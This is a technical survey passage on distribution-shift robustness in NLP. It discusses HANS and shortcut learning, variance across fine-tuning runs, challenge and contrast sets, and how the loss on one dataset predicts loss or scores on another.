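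On ContractNLI, T0-3B and the 3-billion-parameter T5, both used without fine-tuning, had exactly the same accuracy, 46.29%, although their MNLI scores were nine points apart. Most likely, both models gave the same one answer to every question. After training on five examples, the T5 model scored 11.24%, which could be the share of another label. The plotted ContractNLI scores run from about 10% to 45%, so switching from one constant answer to another could change a model's score by almost the full range. The fully fine-tuned model scored 37.1%, which is lower than the score for always giving the most common answer. ContractNLI's premises also average about 1,700 words, against 20 in MNLI, so the length of the text may matter more than any shortcut.

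WANLI is the strongest evidence for the V, because its scores reach about 60%, well above chance, but it doesn't show that NLI as a whole has a V-shaped trend. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models fell on one line when their accuracy on MNLI was plotted against their accuracy on SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, with probit-scaled axes. They also followed a line from MNLI to its "mismatched" test set, which draws on other genres. The agreement method estimated accuracy to within 3% on SNLI and 1% on the mismatched set. Yuan and colleagues had left both test sets out of BOSS, the mismatched set because it was too similar to the ID data. The shape of the trend in NLI therefore depends on the test set, and the V's appeared on three that the team chose because they were hard.

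### Toxicity scores and the share of toxic comments

The falling lines for AdvCivil could also have a simpler cause than shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues tested several language models without fine-tuning, and two of their results are almost mirror images:

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, no examples | 10.6% | 80.9% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt | 89.7% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
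| Sum of the two | 100.3 | 101.1 | 102.1 |

Toxicity detection has two labels, so if one model labeled nearly every comment toxic and the other labeled nearly every comment harmless, their accuracies on each dataset would add up to about 100%, as they do here. In that case, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil would be toxic. A model that gradually labeled fewer comments toxic would then gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil, even if it never learned a shortcut.

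On Implicit Hate, where the toxic share would be a little under 40%, the same change produces a rising line. It starts above the diagonal and crosses it, which matches Yuan and colleagues' description of the trend they found. The fully fine-tuned model scores 63.8% on Implicit Hate, almost the same as LLaMA's 63.6%, so differences along much of this line may have little to do with skill.

Label shares can't fully explain the results, since the fully fine-tuned model scores 57.5% on AdvCivil, far more than a model would score by calling nearly everything harmless. Averaging the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments would separate the two effects, because any constant answer would then score 50% on every dataset.

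### Sample efficiency and robustness

BOSS combines models of different sizes and amounts of training in each plot, so it is hard to tell which change moved a model off the line. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied one factor at a time on 14 datasets for NLI, sentiment analysis and question answering. They tested whether models with higher sample efficiency, which need fewer training examples to reach a given ID score, also have higher OOD scores at that ID score.

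This is plausible because a model that needs few fine-tuning examples may learn fewer patterns specific to the ID dataset. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" is more common in contradictions, and a model fine-tuned on examples without that word can't learn this shortcut.

Two models rarely have exactly the same ID score, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results. They chose the training settings again for every sample size, which is important because the best settings for 100 examples may be poor ones for 100,000. They tested three changes that improve sample efficiency:

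| Change | NLI | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a written prompt | More robust with few examples | More robust with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT models (2 to 24 layers) | Little change | More robust | Little change |
| More pretraining data (10 million to 1 billion tokens) | More robust | More robust | Little change |

The entries describe averages over the OOD datasets. All three changes improved sample efficiency on every task where the team tested them, but their effect on robustness depended on the task. The benefit of prompts disappeared after about 1,000 examples for NLI and 130 for sentiment analysis.

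The results on model size agree with those of Awadalla and colleagues for question answering, and with the separate lines for small and larger T5 models in BOSS's sentiment data. A single line through models of all sizes therefore summarizes the question-answering results better than the sentiment results.

The results for zero-shot models are less consistent. Awadalla and colleagues found them above the line for fully fine-tuned models, while Liu and colleagues found them on or below the line for models fine-tuned with a prompt. The findings don't directly conflict because the baselines differ, but not training on the ID dataset isn't enough to make a model as robust as possible.

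Some dataset pairs again differed from the average. Prompts improved robustness on average, but not on the shift from MNLI to SNLI. More pretraining data made little difference to question answering overall, but it helped on the shift from SQuAD to BioASQ's medical questions.

The clearest reversal occurs in the shift from SST-2 to IMDb. Both datasets contain film reviews labeled positive or negative, but SST-2 uses single sentences and IMDb uses whole paragraphs. Larger models did better on SST-2 and no better on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since a larger model trained on single sentences still has not been trained on long reviews. That seems likely, and shortening the IMDb reviews to a sentence or two would be an easy test. If they are right, model size helps with sentiment analysis only when the training texts are long enough.

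### Several OOD test sets during one fine-tuning run

A model with high effective robustness on one test set may not have it on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this on eight NLI datasets in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026). They fine-tuned models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, and measured accuracy on the other seven datasets throughout training. They removed the neutral examples, which left two labels and a chance level of 50%.

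Good models tend to do well on every test set, so a plain correlation between two OOD scores would mostly reflect ID accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by fitting a curve $f_d$ that predicts the score on OOD test set $d$ from the ID score. They then correlated what was left over:

$$e_d = \text{score}_d - f_d(\text{score}_{\text{ID}}), \qquad \text{partial correlation} = \text{corr}(e_1, e_2)$$

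The leftover $e_d$ is effective robustness, with the baseline fitted to measurements of one model during training instead of measurements of many models. Suppose the curves predict 70% on one test set and 60% on another, and the model scores 73% and 58%, so the leftovers are +3 and −2 percentage points. If the leftovers usually have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative, and a model that is unusually robust on one set tends to be unusually weak on the other.

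The signs varied by model. The table shows three pairs of test sets for models fine-tuned on 128 MNLI examples. SciTail contains science questions, RTE is a general NLI test, PAWS uses sentences with rearranged words, and HANS uses sentences whose shared words are a misleading clue.

| Model | SciTail and RTE | SNLI and PAWS | HANS and ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.53 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
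| OLMo2 7B | −0.93 | −0.86 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.74 | −0.33 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.61 | −0.88 | 0.07 |

Boglioni and colleagues found no clear pattern by model family, model size or training dataset, and concluded that researchers should use several OOD test sets. The accuracies alone support that advice, since OPT 30B fine-tuned on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing.

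The HANS and ANLI column looks like an exception, but the result depends on the curve used for $f_d$. Across the eight models and two training datasets, 15 of the 16 partial correlations for this pair were positive, and the other was −0.02. This would make sense if the same shortcuts lowered accuracy on both sets. When the team used straight lines for $f_d$ instead, only 6 of the 16 were positive.

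The curves fit better than the straight lines, with an average $R^2$ of 0.62 compared with 0.45, so Boglioni and colleagues are probably right to prefer them. Both values are far below the 0.89 to 0.99 for the SQuAD leaderboard models. ID score therefore predicts OOD score much less well during one short fine-tuning run than across many finished models. The straight lines were fitted on plain axes, so part of the curvature could again come from the scale.

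Even an individual correlation of 0.9 may also be unreliable, because successive measurements in one run are not independent and there were only three runs per model. Some of the models were barely better than chance. OLMo2 13B, for example, reached 61.2% on MNLI and between 50.9% and 57.0% on the other seven sets. Near chance, a small change in how often a model answers "yes" could raise its score on a set with many positive examples and lower it on a set with few, much as with the toxicity data. This could produce strong positive or negative correlations without any change in skill.

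SmolLM, the newest of the three models, had higher partial correlations on average than the similarly sized OPT 2.7B. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign of more stable generalisation. That stability may not hold for every training set, since all 21 of SmolLM's partial correlations were positive after fine-tuning on MNLI, but 9 of the 21 were negative after fine-tuning on SNLI. The models may also have seen some of the test sets during pretraining, and the team's checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive.

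## Natural language inference sets built to defeat shortcuts

HANS, one of the eight test sets in the study by Boglioni and colleagues, is a challenge set, meaning its designers chose examples on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. Weaker models score close to 50% on HANS, while the scores of stronger models rise steeply with MNLI accuracy. Copies of one model with almost the same MNLI score can have very different HANS scores.

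### Three shortcuts based on shared words

In MNLI, the premise usually entails (implies) a hypothesis made up entirely of its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on this pattern instead of on the meaning of the sentences, and built HANS to find out. They described three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one above it:

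| Shortcut | A premise is assumed to entail | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

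MNLI's training set has 392,702 examples. Of these, 2,158 support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut gives the right answer for 89% of the examples it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat the missing negation as a sign of contradiction and keep using the shortcut everywhere else.

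HANS consists of 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. For each shortcut, five templates produce pairs where the hypothesis follows and five produce pairs where it doesn't. The sentences describe people such as doctors, lawyers and senators, and either person could plausibly do the action to the other, so a model can't rule out a hypothesis for sounding odd. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, non-entailment, because the difference was often unclear for these sentences. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailment half of HANS, 0% on the other half and 50% overall.

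### Flat scores and then a steep rise

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. SPINN uses the grammatical structure of each sentence, DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and BERT is the only one with large-scale pretraining. The HANS columns are averages over the three shortcuts:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
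| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

From SPINN to BERT, MNLI accuracy rises by 17 points, while HANS accuracy rises by only 4. On a sample of HANS sentences, crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the shortcut is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

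Later models no longer fall on the flat part of the plot. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Among models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best scores were 98.9% on HANS's lexical overlap examples, 70.3% on subsequence and 71.2% on constituent. BERT scored about 56%, 52% and 57% on the same three parts. The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this repeats the lexical overlap score. The three best scores average 80%, so no single model in this group can have scored higher than that on HANS as a whole.

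DeBERTa-v3-base, a successor to BERT, scored 89.7% on MNLI and 98.5% on the lexical overlap examples in HANS. The ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain this sharp rise, because on probit axes the slope for these examples is still about 0.3 between SPINN and BERT and more than 7 between BERT and DeBERTa.

### Why a few counterexamples matter so much

Some simple arithmetic can produce both parts of this curve. Suppose that a share $q$ of MNLI examples contradict the shortcut. Let $r$ be a model's accuracy on examples of this kind and $a$ its accuracy on the rest of MNLI. If the model also gets all of HANS's entailment examples right, then

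$$\text{MNLI} = (1-q)\,a + q\,r, \qquad \text{HANS} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Improving only on ordinary examples raises $a$ and moves a model horizontally to the right on the plot, while improving only on the counterexamples raises $r$ and moves it almost straight up. If $q$ is 2%, getting 60% of the counterexamples right instead of none adds 1.2 points to the MNLI score and 30 points to the HANS score. If models improved first on ordinary examples and only later on counterexamples, the curve would be flat and then steep.

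The real share of counterexamples is much smaller than 2%. The 261 in the training set make up 0.07% of it, and at that rate the 9,815 examples in MNLI's development set would include about seven. Getting 60% of those right would add only 0.04 points. This probably underestimates the benefit, because the same skill should help with other MNLI examples that have a lot of overlap but aren't complete matches.

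McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 55% to about 100%, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The decomposable attention model's MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, perhaps because the extra examples made word overlap less reliable and the model can't use word order instead.

BERT seems to have had the knowledge it needed before these additions. Earlier tests had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects, yet this run scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI contains too little evidence of how such knowledge affects entailment. Lifu Tu and colleagues argued in 2020 that stronger pretrained models do better on challenge sets because they can generalise from the few counterexamples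 in their training data. They also found that longer fine-tuning helps, because models take longer to learn these rare examples.

### One hundred fine-tuning runs

If MNLI accuracy hardly depends on the counterexamples, models with equal MNLI scores could differ widely in accuracy on them. To test this, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output layer.

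| | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailment: lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS non-entailment: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailment: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The original study's score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects was therefore partly bad luck. A researcher with a luckier run could have concluded that BERT usually tells subjects from objects. Sampling error can't explain the 66-point range, because with 1,000 examples it is at most about 3 points either way. But no run scored above 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", paired with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers".

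On MNLI, the runs had similar overall accuracy and also agreed on individual examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815. A plot of lexical overlap accuracy against MNLI accuracy would be close to a vertical line, and its fitted slope would mean very little.

HANS's overall score hides much of this variation because the non-entailment examples for lexical overlap make up only one sixth of the test. A difference of 50 points on those examples changes the total by about 8. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several models 10 times and found a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest overall HANS scores. After adjusting for the sizes of the test sets, they found that the standard deviation between runs was 6.6 to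 18.5 times as large on HANS as on MNLI for six pretrained models of the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet families. For ESIM, the ratio was only 0.8, as one would expect if every run answered "entailment" to nearly every example.

Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to examples that models get right or wrong together. If $c_i$ is 1 when a run answers example $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, the variance of accuracy over $N$ examples is

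$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \text{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\right]$$

The second sum is small for MNLI, whose examples have little in common, and large for HANS. Suppose a template has 1,000 examples and a run has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the examples were independent, the score on that template would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. If each run got either all or none of them right, the standard deviation would be 50 points. Generating more examples from the same templates therefore does little to stabilize HANS scores. Averaging over more runs helps, and a wider variety of sentences would too.

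Choosing the model checkpoint with the best MNLI score, as is usual, gives little assurance of a good HANS score. During training, scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but most correlations between these standard sets and the challenge sets were low.

### Underspecification and inverse trends

A task is underspecified if many models do equally well on the ID data and the training procedure doesn't favor the ones that also do well on OOD data. Teney and colleagues take the term from a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who showed that changing the random seed alone produces a wide range of OOD accuracies on Camelyon17. A vertical line on the plot is the typical sign of underspecification.

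The 100 BERT runs may have reached different solutions. *Linear connectivity reveals generalization strategies*, a 2022 paper by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, studied the low-error regions where training can end up. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that did relatively well on HANS's lexical overlap examples were in one such region, and the runs that relied on shared words were in another. The two groups had nearly the same error on MNLI, so MNLI accuracy does not indicate which region a run is in.

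Teney and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a worse case that they call misspecification, in which the model with the best ID score is not the one with the best OOD score. They show how this can happen in a small linear model. The answer $y$ depends on reliable features $x_{\text{inv}}$, and each unreliable feature is a noisy copy of the answer:

$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha^e \epsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

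The amount of noise, $\alpha^e$, depends on the data source $e$. Using one more copy lowers the ID error if the copies are accurate in the training data, and raises the OOD error if they are much noisier elsewhere. Word overlap is roughly like this, since it predicts the answer well in MNLI but not in HANS.

A decline in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises is easy to miss. Teney and colleagues took 10 versions of an image network trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, retrained the last layer of each 10 times, and measured accuracy after every pass through the data. Within nearly all the versions, longer training was associated with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. When they plotted only the fully trained models from all the versions together, the points formed a vertical line and the decline was no longer visible. The 100 BERT runs were also all fully trained, so any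 similar decline within each run would not have shown up.

As an NLI example of an inverse trend, Teney and colleagues point to results from Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?* These cover five ways of training one model, RoBERTa, on SNLI, with ten OOD scores for each. Three of the ten are the parts of HANS, and the other seven come from two collections of tests, NLI Diagnostics and the Stress Test. The last two columns separate them:

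| Training data or method | SNLI | Average of all ten | HANS (three scores) | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| SNLI with altered copies | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| Debiasing method | 81.8% | 63.4% | 51.2% | 68.6% |
| SNLI without the easiest 90% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 68.4% |

The average over all ten scores rises by 4 points while SNLI accuracy falls by 27, but nearly all of the rise comes from HANS. The average of the other seven scores hardly changes, so the trade-off is less clear than it first looks. Teney and colleagues describe it as an inverse pattern on three benchmarks.

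Even the gain on HANS is hard to interpret. The reported figures probably cover only the non-entailment examples, because the model trained only on SNLI scored 21.7% on the constituent part, and a model that mostly answers "entailment" should score near 50% if both labels are included. Removing the easy examples may have weakened the shortcut, or it may just have made the model answer "entailment" less often, which would also raise the score. Accuracy on the entailment examples would help distinguish these explanations. In question answering, the same kind of filtering lowered OOD accuracy.

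### Ordinary test sets, challenge sets and contrast sets

Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 research papers, which makes it possible to compare challenge sets with ordinary OOD sets. On 14 of the ordinary OOD sets, at least one of their 19 models had more than 90% ID accuracy and lost no more than 3 points. They recommend that researchers stop using these pairs to study robustness. The next table gives some of the results, using the model with the smallest loss on each pair:

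| Trained on | Tested on | Kind of test | Model | ID | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI | Ordinary | T5-11B | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| SNLI | MNLI | Ordinary | T5-3B | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| SNLI | DNLI | Ordinary | T5-Large | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| SNLI | HANS, subsequence | Challenge | T5-3B | 92.2% | 70.3% |
| SNLI | HANS, constituent | Challenge | DeBERTa-v3-large | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | Challenge | T5-11B | 92.1% | 50.8% |

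Challenge sets are harder on the whole, but an ordinary set can be hard too. Every model trained on SNLI lost at least 31 points on DNLI, an ordinary set that uses sentences from dialogues. Some challenge sets have become easy. The best score on Breaking NLI, which tests simple word meanings, was 97.9%. ANLI, the set with a V-shaped relation to MNLI in BOSS, remained hard, with best scores between 49.6% and 66.0% on its three rounds.

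Results on PAWS-QQP suggest that models also use the word-overlap shortcut outside NLI. In QQP, models decide whether two questions are duplicates. PAWS-QQP contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, and the best models classified about half of them correctly.

The model with the smallest drop in accuracy isn't always robust. Among models trained on MNLI, OPT-125M had the smallest drop on HANS's subsequence examples, from 74.4% to 56.1%. The lower figure is close to the score for always answering "entailment", and the drop was small mainly because the model's accuracy was low to begin with.

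A contrast set tests models on small edits to existing examples, most of which change the right answer. Researchers often report consistency, the share of examples for which a model gets every version right. If an edit changes the right answer but not the feature a model relies on, the model will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. Random mistakes also make consistency lower than accuracy, as with the strict scoring of the rewritten MATH problems.

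Gupta and colleagues found that Flan-T5-11B's consistency was well below its accuracy on the original examples for most tasks, and asking the model to explain its reasoning first didn't help on any of them. The main exception was sentiment analysis, where the best fine-tuned model scored 99.6% on the original film reviews and 95.7% on the edited ones.

The choice of training data may matter more than model size for HANS. T5-11B trained on WANLI scored 92.0% on HANS overall and 97.8% on the subsequence examples, on which the best model trained on MNLI or SNLI scored 70.3%. Its ID accuracy was only 78.3%, but that was measured on WANLI's own, harder test set, so it can't be compared directly with MNLI accuracy or counted as another case of an inverse trend.

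### One shortcut at a time

A challenge set measures whether a model relies on the shortcut its designers had in mind. HANS's even split between entailment and non-entailment is also a design choice, so a HANS score isn't an estimate of accuracy on any natural source of text. T5-11B's accuracy fell only 1.3 points from MNLI to SNLI, and counterexamples to the shortcut are presumably rare in SNLI too.

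A model can also learn to pass HANS without learning much about sentence meaning. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on extra HANS-like examples, then gave it another word-order test, whose sentences compare things such as a cat and a dog. The extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailment examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. When they left six of the 30 templates out of the extra training data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow. The data still included passive sentences where it doesn't, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" to every passive.

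Reporting accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS helps catch this kind of overcorrection. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT did well on the non-entailment examples with one debiasing method, but its accuracy on the entailment examples fell to 72%. With most other methods, its entailment accuracy stayed near 100%.

### HANS scores in 2025 and 2026

Small fine-tuned models still fall on the flat part of the plot. In *UNMASK*, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 52.4% on HANS over three runs, about the same as in 2019. Among the debiasing methods that kept entailment accuracy high, the best raised this average to 65.0%. Scores still varied a lot between runs. That method averaged 55% on non-entailment lexical-overlap examples, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

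*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS examples. Since only half of the examples have that label, the models' accuracy was at most 55.3%.

Fine-tuned larger models such as DeBERTa and T5 moved past the flat part of the trend, but size alone was not enough for prompted models. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, scored 56.2% on HANS with eight solved examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on MNLI was only about 60%, so it probably performed poorly on NLI in general.

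There seem to be no published HANS scores for the strongest language models of 2026. These models would probably have little trouble with sentences this simple, but a high score would be hard to interpret because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in their training data.

Results from *JustLogic* (2025) suggest that word overlap now matters mostly for weaker models. The benchmark tests whether models can judge if a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. A rule based on little more than whether the statement appears in the paragraph answers 71.8% of the questions correctly. The revised paper rescores every model on the questions where this rule can't help. The weaker models lost a lot of accuracy, but the strongest, GPT-5.5, lost very little, so its lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

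## Predicting one language-model loss or score from another

The scores compared so far measure how often models answer correctly. Developers who pretrain language models usually track a finer measure, the loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the correct text. When researchers plot models' loss on one dataset against their loss on another, the points fall close to a smooth curve, which depends far more on the pretraining data than on the models' design. Benchmark scores are less regular, partly because of how multiple-choice scoring works and partly because some models have been trained more on the kind of task in the benchmark.

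### Why loss is smoother than accuracy

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and its loss on a dataset is the average over all tokens. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and 0.5 gives 0.69, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

Researchers can also measure loss on a multiple-choice question by treating the correct answer as the continuation of the question. Suppose the probability a model gives the correct answer rises from 1% to 5%, while a wrong answer stays at 6%. The loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0, but the model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. A further rise to 7% lowers the loss only a little, but the model now picks the correct answer. Loss therefore measures gradual progress that accuracy doesn't,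 even in models that do no better than guessing.

### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that converts one loss into another. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from ordinary web pages to computer code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For models trained on source 0 and tested on source 1, the team fitted a shifted power law:

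$$L_1(f) \approx K\,\big(L_0(f) - E_0\big)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}$$

- $f$ is a model trained on source 0.
- $L_0(f)$ and $L_1(f)$ are its losses on source 0 and source 1.
- $E_0$ is the loss on source 0 that such models would approach with unlimited size and training data.
- $E_{1|0}$ is the loss on source 1 that the same models would approach.
- $K$ stretches the curve vertically, and $\kappa$ sets how much it bends.

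Nobody can measure $E_0$ and $E_{1|0}$ directly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated each from a separate curve that predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + (u + v)^{\beta}, \qquad u = (A/N)^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad v = B/D$$

Here $E$ is the limit they wanted, $u$ shrinks as models get larger, and $v$ shrinks as they train on more text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. That leaves only $K$ and $\kappa$ to fit in the first formula.

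If $\kappa$ is 1, the relation between the two losses is a straight line. If it is above 1, improvements on source 0 bring smaller and smaller improvements on source 1, and if it is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones. The next table uses the team's fitted values for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It shows the predicted loss on the correct answers of three benchmarks:

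| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag (κ = 1.08) | MMLU science and technology (κ = 0.53) | ARC-Easy (κ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.91 |

The FineWeb-Edu loss falls by 0.50 between the first two rows and by half as much between the last two. The HellaSwag loss also falls about half as much the second time, but the ARC-Easy loss falls by 1.03 and then by 0.81. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that text resembling ARC-Easy may be rare in the pretraining data, so models learn it only when they are large or late in training. The curves bent the other way for models trained on English text and tested on code, where further progress on English improved results on code less and less.

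The formula is closer to a probit line than it looks. Subtracting the two limits and taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

$$\log\big(L_1 - E_{1|0}\big) = \kappa \log\big(L_0 - E_0\big) + \log K$$

The slope is $\kappa$ and the offset is $\log K$. These axes depend on two estimated limits that change with the datasets, whereas the probit scale is the same for every test. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think errors in these limits are often the cause when their fits fail.

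The two formulas also have different limits. On a rising probit line, a model that approaches 100% ID accuracy also approaches 100% OOD accuracy. Under the shifted power law, a model can reach the lowest possible loss on its own source and still have a high loss on other data. The estimated lowest possible loss on HellaSwag is 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb, a general web collection, and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, a code collection. If these estimates are right, no amount of extra StarCoder data would close that gap.

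To test whether the curves extrapolate, the team trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, with about 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves. The predictions were usually good. In a harder test, they predicted a large model's benchmark loss on a new training dataset from eight small runs on that dataset and earlier runs on FineWeb-Edu. The better of their two methods was off by 1.2% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Assuming the same loss as the large FineWeb-Edu model gave errors of 9.2% and 24.8%. On the MMLU science questions, extrapolating from compute alone worked slightly better than either method, with an error of 5.9% against 6.4%.

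### Changing one part of pretraining at a time

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training recipe, so their study can't show which choices determine the curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which choices matter using more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of models saved at different points in training). They trained Llama and Mamba models with up to 420 million parameters and added public models with up to 20 billion. Llama is a transformer, the most common design for language models, while Mamba is a state-space model, a quite different design.

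For each configuration, the team fitted a shifted power law to between 200 and 800 checkpoints. They then changed one factor and checked whether the new models' checkpoints fell on the old curve. To compare models that split text into different tokens, they measured loss in bits per byte of text. The table gives the area between the old and new curves over a range of 2 bits per byte on the horizontal axis:

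| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Dividing by the range gives an average vertical gap of about 0.11 bits per byte for pretraining data and about 0.01 or less for everything else. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a large text collection, moved the curve slightly. The law also described Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge well, although the model never did better than chance on that test.

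These figures are averages over several datasets, and individual benchmarks follow the trend less closely. The next table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The validation loss is averaged over five general text collections, and the benchmark loss over five tasks, including the two in the last columns. C4 is another web collection.

| Pretraining data | Model | Validation loss | Benchmark loss | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
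|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 6.07 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74. Without MMLU, the difference falls below 0.2, and the C4 model is slightly better on two of the four remaining tasks. Pretraining data therefore has a large effect on benchmark loss, but that effect depends on the benchmark.

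Architecture can also matter. Among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's ARC-Easy loss is 0.46 lower than Llama's. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.52 difference between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. In a pair of somewhat smaller models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss is also lower, by 0.36.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report two exceptions. On some datasets, checkpoints with a high loss, mostly from early in training, did not fit the power law well. A group of public models that other researchers had trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 also fell clearly off the expected curves. These models use weight tying, meaning the same weights encode input tokens and predict output tokens. The team suspects that weight tying explains the difference but did not test this. Their list of optimizer settings is also incomplete, because most of their runs with Adam, a common optimizer,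 failed to converge and they excluded those runs.

### The missing ID–OOD pair

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no paired ID and OOD datasets like those used in image studies. They compared general text collections with each other and with benchmark tasks. They usually put the loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis, whatever the models were trained on, so that dataset is ID for some models and OOD for the rest.

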